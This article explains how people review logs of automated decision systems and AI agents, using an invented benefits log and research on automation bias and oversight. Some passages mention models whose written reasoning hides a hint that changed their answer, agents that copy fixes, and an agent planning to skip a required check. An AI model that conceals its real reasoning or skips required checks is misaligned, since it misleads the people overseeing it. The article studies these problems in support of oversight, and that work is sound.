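# Human skill in reading the logs of automated AI decisions

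## What a decision log contains and what a reviewer does with it

Automated decision systems decide individual cases or recommend decisions, such as whether to pay a benefit claim, which documents a company must hand over in a lawsuit, or whether a scan needs a second look. Some apply written rules, and others use statistical models to score each case. A newer kind, the AI agent, is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser. Most of these systems log their actions as they run (the EU's AI Act requires this of high-risk systems), and organisations ask people to read the logs and catch the decisions that went wrong.

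Reading a decision log differs from deciding the case oneself because the reader sees only what the system recorded, and usually an answer is already on the screen.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record produced by running an AI system, including inputs, outputs, tool results, time stamps, settings and error codes. A transcript is the part of an agent's or chatbot's log containing the sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Metadata is the contextual information needed to understand an entry. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance on manufacturing records from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the example of the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as "mg".

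An audit trail is narrower than a log. It is a protected, time-stamped record of who or what created, changed or approved an entry. For a run on a laboratory instrument, FDA expects the trail to include the user's name, the time, the processing settings and the reason for any reprocessing. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes an agent system that leaves old entries unedited and records each correction as a new entry that points back to the original. Some systems also store in each entry a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the previous entry, so that an entry altered later no longer matches its stored hash.

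### One line per case, or thousands of steps

A scoring system's record of a decision can fit on one line. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) lists an identifier for the input, the model version, the probabilities the model produced, the threshold in force and the final label. The record includes the threshold because the same score, such as 0.64, can lead to refusal under one policy and payment under another. Offices where a person reviews decisions will also want to record the reviewer's action and a reason code, which is a short standard label for why the system decided as it did.

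How much of this a log records in practice depends on its format. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a format that can record the fraction of expected inputs that were present, the model's confidence, any override (a reviewer's decision that replaces the system's) and the time the reviewer took to make it. But its ten required fields include neither the inputs nor the score. A record at the least detailed of its three levels would pass validation, but nobody could use it to check whether two similar claimants were treated similarly.

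Entries can also be missing. Open Policy Agent is open-source software that checks requests against written rules. Its documentation, *Decision Logs*, explains how operators can mask fields, discard whole classes of decision and cap the number of entries per second. Masking a field leaves a note on the entry, but discarding a decision leaves no entry at all. One example in the documentation discards every request of a certain type that the software allowed, so a reader of that log would find only refusals and could not work out how common they were.

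Even a complete log entry may contain little information. *Brain API* (2026) compares an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests with its own richer format, using six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards. A reader could answer two of them from the ordinary log. That log didn't record the alternatives or which of several capabilities the system had picked, and it held too little information to reproduce the decision. The richer format scored six out of six, but its own designers wrote the questions, so the ordinary log's score is more informative.

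*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, the list of tools and any standing instructions to the model. During execution, the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool and receives a result or error message, then repeats the process for a few rounds or for thousands. The outputs are the final submission and, in a test, the grade. Parts of the input are often held by different companies or in different software layers, so it can take work to establish what information the agent had.

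Decision logs are hard to keep short because the outcome alone leaves out much of what happened. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of the code both get the same "fail". An agent that successfully repairs a bug may have worked out the problem or copied the fix from the project's history.

### Eight rows from an invented log

In the invented log below, a benefits office uses a model to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely a claimant is to be ineligible for housing support. If the estimate is below the threshold, the system pays without human review. Otherwise, it proposes a refusal, which a reviewer must confirm or override. The seconds run from when the case opens on the reviewer's screen. Amounts are in euros a month.

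| Row | Time | Case | Income | Rent | Months at address | Model | Score | Threshold | System's decision | Reason code | Reviewer action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:02 | 2041 | 1,140 | 620 | 26 | 4.1 | 0.31 | 0.60 | Pay | none | none |
| 2 | Mon 09:10 | 2042 | 2,900 | 540 | 48 | 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.60 | Refuse | Income | Confirm, 190 s |
| 3 | Mon 11:47 | 2043 | 1,210 | 650 | 7 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.60 | Pay | none | none |
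| 4 | Tue 10:15 | 2044 | 1,205 | 650 | 7 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | Refuse | Short tenancy | Confirm, 95 s |
| 5 | Tue 10:31 | 2045 | 1,090 | 580 | empty; default 0 | 4.2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | Refuse | Short tenancy | Confirm, 70 s |
| 6 | Tue 10:40 | 2046 | 1,480 | 700 | 15 | 4.2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | Refuse | Rent too high for income | Confirm, 4 s |
| 7 | Tue 14:20 | 2047 | 1,320 | 610 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.69 | 0.60 | Refuse | Short tenancy | Override: pay, 380 s; "lease renewed" |
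| 8 | Wed 09:04 | 2048 | 1,260 | 640 | 9 | 4.2 | 0.66 | 0.70 | Pay | none | none |

Row 1 shows a payment made on a score far below the threshold. Nobody looked at the case, so the row would look the same if the claimant had misstated their income and should not have been paid.

In row 2, the system refused someone with a high income, and the reviewer agreed after about three minutes. The row cannot show what the reviewer read in that time.

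Row 3 shows a payment on a score just short of the line, and taken alone it gives no hint that anything is amiss. Then comes row 4: the same rent, the same seven months at the address, an income five euros lower, and a refusal. Between the two claims, version 4.2 of the model replaced version 4.1. It is tempting to stop there and blame the new version, but row 4 cannot show that. The model may use facts that the log leaves out, such as household size or earlier claims, and the two claimants may differ on those. To find out, someone has to run case 2043 through version 4.2 and case 2044 through version 4.1, which is possible only if the office kept the old model and the full inputs. (A log that holds personal data only as hashes, as Solozobov recommends for privacy, lets a reader check that an input is unaltered but not read it.)

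Row 5 shows that the tenancy field arrived empty and that the system entered a zero. It cannot show how long the claimant has lived at the address, or whether the claimant skipped the question or the form lost the answer. This log marks the zero as a default. Without that mark, the row would look like a claim from someone who had just moved in.

Row 6 shows that someone clicked "confirm" four seconds after the case opened, so it is very unlikely that anyone read documents on that screen. The refusal could still be correct, and the reviewer may not have been careless, since they may have studied a paper file beforehand. A supervisor would want to see the same reviewer's times on other cases. This log has no column for the reviewer's name, so the supervisor would have to get it from the audit trail.

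In row 7, the system proposed refusal, but the reviewer paid and left a note about a renewed lease. The row does not show which of them was right. An office that counts every override as a model error will attribute some of its reviewers' mistakes to the model.

Row 8 shows a payment on a score of 0.66, higher than the 0.64 that led to a refusal in row 4. The threshold column shows that the threshold rose overnight from 0.60 to 0.70. Without that column, the two rows would seem to contradict each other. A reviewer would again need the audit trail to find out who changed the threshold and why.

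### Single decisions, like cases, whole periods

A reader can do three different things with these rows. One is to judge a single decision by comparing its row with the case file and the rules, which is how someone would catch the default in row 5.

Reviewers compare like cases to find inconsistency, meaning different decisions on cases that are alike in every respect that should matter. Rows 3 and 4 may be an example. Even a diligent reviewer working through the queue would probably never notice them, because the system paid case 2043 without review and only case 2044 reached a reviewer. Someone has to look up case 2043 separately to compare the two.

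Reviewers compare periods to look for drift, a lasting change in a system's inputs, decisions or accuracy. On Monday the system proposed refusal in one case out of three, and on Tuesday in four out of four. With only seven cases, this difference is almost no evidence of drift, which reviewers can detect only in much larger counts. Dubois and colleagues draw a similar distinction for agents, between signals in a single message, signals in a whole transcript and patterns across many transcripts. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a single transcript whether agents that reason at greater length succeed more often.

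### A stated reason is evidence, not the cause

Row 4 gives "short tenancy" as the reason for refusal. But the claimant in row 3 had also lived at the address for seven months and got the money, so short tenancy cannot by itself account for the difference. In row 5, the same code describes a zero that the system supplied. In both rows the code is useful because it directs the reader to a field to check, but it doesn't establish why the score came out as it did. Solozobov concedes that for neural networks, a log in his own format can record the input, the output and the authority under which the system acted, but not the rules applied or options weighed, because no list of these exists.

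Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can mislead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that information may flow from the prompt to the answer through the reasoning, or it may flow directly, without the reasoning affecting the answer. If the prompt contains a misleading hint, a model may switch its answer to match while the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. The text can contain everything needed to reach the answer (it is sufficient) even if the model didn't use it (it was not necessary).

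How often this happens varies a great deal. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The rates also depend on how the texts are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A quiz with planted hints is different from an agent at work, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a real log.

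A second difficulty is that people can misread a model's reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people with university degrees the reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. Each question marked one sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four would change the marked sentence if it were removed. The researchers had found the answer by removing each sentence and rerunning the model. Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In one problem about a runner, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". It changed when the researchers removed a filler line about breaking the problem down step by step, but not when they removed the earlier sentence that gave the distance. The participants were not trained reviewers, and spotting a bad decision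 is a different task from tracing which sentence produced which. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust the feeling of having followed a model's reasoning.

Reasoning text is still useful to a reviewer because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, an agent's intent often appears there before any action reflects it. If the text includes a plan to skip a required check, the reviewer can follow that up in the tool calls. The absence of such a plan is much less informative.

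### Who reads, and how readers go wrong

The person in the reviewer column of the invented log decides each case before the decision takes effect. An auditor samples decisions afterwards, including ones no human saw. In this office, only an auditor would have opened row 1 or row 3. Reviews and audits take time from the same hours. In the fraud-screening scheme of *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), each random audit of an automated decision uses one unit of that day's review capacity, but the evidence from it may arrive much later, once the true outcome is known.

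An investigator works backwards from a known harm, and the decision log is rarely enough for that. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises "reviewability", an approach by Cobbe, Lee and Singh that requires suitable records at every stage, from commissioning and model building to the decision and its investigation. An investigator looking into row 4 would want the test results for version 4.2 and the name of whoever approved its release.

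All of them are susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. This bias causes both commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is following an automated output that is wrong. If the claimant in row 5 has lived at the address for years and was therefore entitled to the money, the reviewer who confirmed the refusal made this error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An auditor would make this error if the income in row 1 were false and they passed over it because the score was low.

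Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. The four seconds in row 6 might be an example, but we would need to know how often the system is wrong on such cases. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experiments, found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

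## What the task demands: rare errors, inconsistency and drift

An office is unlikely to keep a system that is often wrong, so the errors reviewers look for are usually rare. Rare errors are easier to miss, and it is hard to tell from a sample how many there are or whether the number is rising.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how people make decisions from noisy evidence, for example whether they have seen a face before. A reviewer reading a log has the same sort of problem, and their review of each decision has four possible outcomes. Flagging a wrong decision is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Flagging a right decision is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection.

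Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer reads them all, catches 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the right ones. The reviewer therefore catches 35 of the 50 wrong decisions, misses 15, and flags about 48 of the 950 right ones. Only about 42% of the roughly 83 flags are correct.

The figure is low mostly because of the prevalence, the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong. The table keeps the reviewer the same and changes only the prevalence.

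| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 50 | 12% |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 48 | 42% |
| 200 | 140 | 60 | 40 | 78% |

A manager who saw only that 88% of a reviewer's flags were false alarms might call the reviewer careless, although the same person would look reliable on a system that made more errors. The share of correct judgements is also a poor measure. When 5% of cases contain errors, the reviewer judges about 94% of cases correctly, while someone who approved everything unread would score 95%.

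Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, makes the general case against percent correct with two imaginary people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces they saw earlier and rejects 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but rejects only 50% of the new ones, which averages 74%. The two are about equally good at telling old faces from new, but the second scores lower because they are readier to say "old".

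The theory therefore measures two things separately. Discriminability, written d′, is how well someone tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion is how much evidence they want before they say yes. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Both people in the memory test have a d′ of about 2. The reviewer above has 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. (The formula assumes that the evidence for right and wrong decisions follows two normal curves of equal spread, which may not hold for decision logs.)

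Suppose the same reviewer gets tired of raising false alarms and flags only the plainest cases, so the false alarm rate drops from 5% to 1%. With d′ unchanged, the hit rate falls to 44%. At 5% prevalence, misses rise from 15 to 28 and false alarms fall from 48 to about 10. About 70% of the flags are now correct, so the reviewer will seem to have improved to anyone who checks only the flags, although nearly twice as many wrong decisions get through. Whether this is better overall depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does compared with a wasted second look, and the office should decide that rather than leave it to each reviewer.

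An office that tests its reviewers needs to include right decisions as well as wrong ones. Wixted points out that someone with no memory can score 100% on a test containing only old faces (ones shown earlier) by always saying "old". Similarly, a reviewer tested only on seeded errors (known mistakes placed in the queue) could pass by marking every decision wrong.

How well an overseer can tell faulty decisions from sound ones also depends on the log. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection and gives three preconditions: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly. If the log leaves out a cue, skill in reading cannot make up for it.

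### Why people miss rare errors

The table assumed that the reviewer catches 70% of wrong decisions however rare they are. In experiments, when targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them, which researchers call the prevalence effect.

Most of the evidence on rare targets comes from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-rayed bag, and report whether it is there. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues brought the problem of rare targets into research on visual attention in the 2000s. In experiments since then, making targets rarer has raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30–40% or more, according to the review in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Targets are even rarer in real screening than in most laboratory tasks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image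 perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons of low target prevalence (1–30%) with medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, with their criterion shifting by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The review also found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. This fits with *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which cites studies showing the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

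The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

The shift was also larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn to expect nothing after a long run of "correct, nothing there". Reviewers of decisions rarely find out after each case whether they were right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. Their standard might even move the other way. In some classification tasks without feedback, people widened a category as its members became scarce, so a reviewer whose system had improved might begin to flag borderline cases that they used to let through.

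*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why people miss rare targets. The study analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T of a given colour among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a target, the 10% group reported more mind wandering, and once the analysis accounted for this, the target's prevalence explained little more of the difference in misses.

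The researchers left open whether prevalence has an effect of its own, since the rival statistical models were often close and two decades of work point to a direct effect. They also couldn't assign people to mind-wander, so their causal claim needs more support. The cause matters considerably in practice. If a shifted criterion causes the misses, an office should change what reviewers expect to find, but if boredom does, shorter sessions and more varied work look like better remedies.

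Most remedies for missing rare targets have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Detection of rare targets improved only when they added short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected if they shifted the criterion without changing discriminability. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal monetary rewards for targets somewhat improved detection of rare ones, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward.

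None of these people were reading decision logs. They could recognise a weapon in a bag by its shape, but a reviewer can see that the default zero in the invented log is wrong only by comparing it with the case file. It's plausible that log reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare, but we can't tell from these experiments how many more.

### How many cases to read

Suppose 2% of a system's decisions are wrong, and an auditor picks cases at random. The chance that a single case is right is 0.98, so the chance that *n* cases are all right is 0.98 to the power *n*. This falls below 5% at 149 cases. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing even one error therefore has to read 149 cases. At an error rate of 5% the number is 59, and at 0.1% it is 2,995. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the error rate.)

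The calculation assumes that the auditor catches every error. If they catch only 70%, as in the earlier example, the rate of errors they can see is 1.4%, and they need 213 cases.

Estimating the error rate also takes many more cases than finding a single error. An auditor who finds three errors in 149 cases can estimate a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to nearly 6%. That sample is too small to show whether the system makes one mistake in 100 or one in 20.

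The cases also have to be chosen at random. Reviewers in the invented benefits office see only proposed refusals, so they could read thousands of cases without finding a single wrongful payment. Software that selects suspicious cases for review helps by raising the proportion of errors in the queue. But the error rate in that queue is not the system's error rate, and nobody sees the mistakes the software missed. An office that uses such software therefore also needs to review a random sample.

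### Telling drift from chance

Suppose the office's system decides 400 claims a week and normally refuses 20% of them. The weekly refusal rate will vary even if the system stays the same, because different people apply each week. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 400, or 2 percentage points.

A week at 24% is therefore two standard errors above normal. Chance alone produces a gap that large, up or down, in about one week out of 22, or two or three times a year. A supervisor who calls a meeting after every such week will soon stop doing so.

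Four consecutive weeks at 24% contain 1,600 decisions, which reduces the standard error to 1 point and puts the rate four standard errors above the normal 20%. Chance would produce this in fewer than one in 10,000 four-week periods. This calculation holds only if the supervisor counts consecutive weeks, rather than picking the four highest of the year, and if the claims are independent. If a factory closes and 60 of its former workers apply in the same week, the rate can move by more than 2 points even though the system is working as before.

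Drift in accuracy is harder to see than drift in the refusal rate, because someone first has to establish which decisions were wrong. Suppose an auditor checks 50 random cases a week, and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. On average the auditor will find two errors a week instead of one. But even at the old rate, 26% of weeks would have had two or more errors, so it could take the auditor months to notice that the error rate had doubled.

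The overall refusal rate can also change substantially when the mix of cases changes, even if the system treats every claimant as before. Suppose the system refuses 10% of renewals and 40% of first-time claims. If renewals fall from 80% of cases to 60%, the overall refusal rate rises from 16% to 22%.

A change in the mix of cases can also hide a real change in refusal rates. If the rates rise to 12% for renewals and 44% for first-time claims while renewals grow to 87.5% of the work, the overall rate is still 16%. A reviewer can catch both problems by comparing periods separately for each case type, if the log records it.

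### What might have changed

Once a reviewer is satisfied that a change is real, they need to find out what kind it is, since the remedies differ.

The inputs may have changed, for example because rents rose, a redesigned form dropped the tenancy field, or more first-time claimants applied. A reviewer can see this in the log by comparing the distribution of each field across periods, including how often it was empty. The decisions may still be right if the new cases resemble those the developers used to build the model.

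The relation between the inputs and the correct answer may have changed, which is often called concept drift. Suppose a new law entitles people to housing support after three months at an address instead of twelve. The claims look the same as before, the model gives them the same scores, and the refusal rate stays at 20%, but many of the refusals are now wrong. Nothing in the log shows this. To detect it, someone has to judge recent cases again under the current rules, which produces new ground truth (the labels taken as correct when scoring a system or a reviewer).

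The model version or settings may have changed, as they did twice in the invented log. This is the easiest cause to trace if the log records version and threshold, because the reviewer can compare the date of the change with the date of the shift. Matching dates aren't proof, since a new form may have arrived the same week. Rerunning old cases through both versions separates the two explanations. Experiments have also tested whether people notice a changed system without such help.

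Offices easily forget a fourth possible cause, which is a change in the reviewers. If overrides rise from 5% to 8%, the model may have got worse, or the reviewers may have begun to flag cases that they used to accept. An office can check by adding a few old cases to the queue unannounced. If reviewers now override decisions that they once confirmed on the same facts, their standard has changed.

Someone who reviews one case at a time is badly placed to notice these problems. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers or others watch aggregate figures and may retrain the system. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits individual diagnoses while clinical safety officers watch for drift. They have to talk to each other, because perhaps only the radiologist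 can tell that a diagnosis is wrong and only the safety officers can tell that such errors are becoming more common.

### Testing for consistency

To test whether a system treats like cases alike, a reviewer first has to decide what makes cases alike. The scheme's rules should settle this. If income, rent and length of tenancy determine entitlement, two claimants who match on all three should get the same decision, whatever their names or the day they applied.

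The reviewer can then look for matched pairs in the log, but cases that look matched may differ in facts that the log leaves out, as cases 2043 and 2044 may. A stronger method is to copy a real case, change one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's name or the order of the attached documents, and run both versions through the system. Everything else is identical, so a difference in the score must come from that detail or from variation between runs.

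A reviewer can check for that second possibility with repeated runs. A fixed scoring formula gives the same score every time, but a language model that picks its words partly at random may approve a claim on one run and refuse it on the next. If it refuses a certain claim 70% of the time, two runs will give different decisions 42% of the time. So the reviewer should run each version of the case repeatedly and check whether decisions differ more often between the two versions than between runs of the same version.

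A few repeats don't establish much. If a system gives the unusual answer once in ten runs, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all give the usual one, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the unusual answer.

Comparing scores as well as decisions helps, because any threshold will separate some almost identical claimants, and retraining the model won't change that. A score gap of 0.12 between two claimants whose incomes differ by five euros is a better reason to investigate than the fact that only one of them was paid. Matching decisions don't prove much either, since a system can wrongly refuse both claimants in every pair.

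Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) that signal detection covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but only once someone has chosen a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses their example of a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as a sign of unfairness under the standard set by the system's provider. The article points out that whether the overseer is bound by that standard is still an open legal question.

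The groups in the example are also too small to show much about how the system generally behaves. With ten people in each group, the difference is 10 percentage points and its standard error is about 21. Inviting one more woman would have removed the difference. The same rates would start to be informative at around 180 candidates in each group. The overseer may still have good reason to look again at the women who were turned down, since each of them has a claim to a fair decision whatever the statistics show.

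Software can help pick out cases for this kind of check. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a fairness monitor that alerts the user to outputs that may be unfair. The paper presents better oversight as a possible benefit of the monitor, but the user still has to examine each flagged output and judge whether it is unfair.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Besides detecting a problem, a reviewer has to be able to do something about it, and want to. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

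- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Causal power** is the ability to change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer no such power, and neither does an override that the office ignores by default.
- **Self-control** is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Someone may lack it because they are exhausted, or because the job is so dull that any normal person's attention would drift.
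- **Fitting intentions** means that the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other people's interests. A hiring manager who must also fill posts with the highest-scoring candidates may not want to find the scores unfair.

The paper leaves competence off the list because being competent means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which knowledge, power and self-control already cover. It also argues that a person who has these three is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This is uncomfortable for employers, because if the office deletes the old model, its reviewers can't find out why cases 2043 and 2044 came out differently, and it would be unfair to blame them for not knowing.

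These conditions come from conceptual argument, not an experiment, and words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. That is reasonable, but an office still can't work out from the four conditions how many errors its reviewers will catch. A willing, rested and well-informed reviewer may miss 15 wrong decisions out of 50. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which at least gives an office something to measure. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, suggest measures such as whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs.

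### What a reviewer has to be able to do

Six competences follow from these demands. Each has a part that a person can learn and a part that only the organisation can supply.

| Competence | What the reviewer does | What the organisation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Domain judgement | Decides from the file and the rules whether a claim should succeed | Reviewers with experience of the work; access to the full file |
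| Knowledge of the system | Knows what the score means, which inputs it uses and where it tends to fail | Documentation, test results and notice of every change |
| Checking a record's completeness | Spots empty fields, defaults and missing entries | A log that marks defaults and records version, threshold and case type |
| Statistical reasoning | Judges whether a sample is large enough and whether a shift exceeds chance | Random samples, aggregate figures and someone to do the harder sums |
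| Independent judgement | Forms a view of the case that doesn't simply follow the system's answer | Enough time, and a screen that can hide the answer at first |
| Documenting and escalating | Records what was wrong and on what evidence, and passes on what they can't fix | A named person who has to respond, and authority to override |

Of the six skills, domain judgement and statistical reasoning depend most on the individual reader, although one person needn't have both. A former caseworker may recognise a wrongful refusal at once but not know whether a weekly figure of 24% is high. Checking that a log is complete is also a personal habit, but it works only if gaps in the log are visible.

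Whether overseers judge independently depends partly on how the task is set up. Sterz and colleagues explain that a system's output can act as an anchor, so that a judge who has seen a high risk score becomes more alert to facts that agree with it. Overseers can guard against this by making up their minds before they see the output, or they can be required to think about the case for a while before deciding. However, people like the system less when they have to do this, and in a busy office they will also get through fewer cases.

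Reviewers who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but documentation rules can also discourage overrides. If only an override requires a written report, confirming is easier, and Sterz and colleagues warn that some reviewers will confirm decisions they would otherwise have overturned. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that incentive.

Escalation fails when nobody is clearly responsible for it. Gaube and colleagues used a hiring system to try out their template for describing oversight. They found that two people shared the formal duty to oversee the system, so each might leave a problem to the other.

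The organisation also decides how much time reviewers have. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning where the system tended to award points wrongly, or concentrating on borderline grades. They also asked for a clear account of their role and more insight into how the system reached its grades. The participants were experts in the subjects tested, so a lack of domain knowledge was probably not their main difficulty.

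## Experiments on over-trust and on noticing change

Experts can also go wrong because the system's answer is already on the screen. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

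| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

The researchers in this experiment supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, and the readings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. A high rate is practical for researchers because at 2% each radiologist would have to read 600 mammograms to meet 12 wrong suggestions. The high rate may not exaggerate the problem, since, given the prevalence effect,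 people might accept a wrong suggestion even more readily from a system that is nearly always right.

The table compares reading with right AI suggestions to reading with wrong ones, and doesn't include reading without AI. Part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers may therefore come from right suggestions helping them. A smaller study that Sánchez describes did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report on the study, adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Missing a cancer that the AI also missed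 is an omission error, whereas following a wrong BI-RADS suggestion is a commission error.

An AI system can cause such errors and still improve screening overall. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. But this average benefit does little to help someone whose job is to catch the system's mistakes.

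### When a correction takes effort

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct an AI system less often when each correction takes a little extra work. They had 2,784 US residents, recruited through a crowdwork site, check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", though here too the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and the other half could move on without doing so.

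People who had to type in the right value made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was slightly higher (68% vs. 66%), though a regression that adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors found no reliable difference. The extra step seems mainly to have made people less willing to call a figure wrong. In a benefits office, where a missed error can leave someone without housing support, the harm from missing more errors probably outweighs the benefit of rejecting fewer correct figures.

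Beck and colleagues propose that one group judge whether each suggestion is right and another correct those the first group flags. Nobody would then save effort by approving a wrong figure.

The kind of error made a much bigger difference than the extra step. People caught 82% of figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits. They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, which they could also check against the table. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

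The researchers offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it, so a larger one might have worked, but participants may already have been doing their best.

The time participants spent on a figure was also a poor guide to how well they judged it. They averaged 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. A four-second confirmation like the one in row 6 of the invented log is still suspicious, but one that took a minute shouldn't reassure a supervisor.

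Some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is weak evidence for hiring sceptics, because Beck and colleagues scored people on the last seven figures, of which four were wrong. That gave an advantage to anyone inclined to say "wrong", and marking every figure wrong would have scored 57%. If only 5% of decisions were wrong, the same inclination could do more harm through false alarms than good through catching errors.

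### Checking an answer one has already seen

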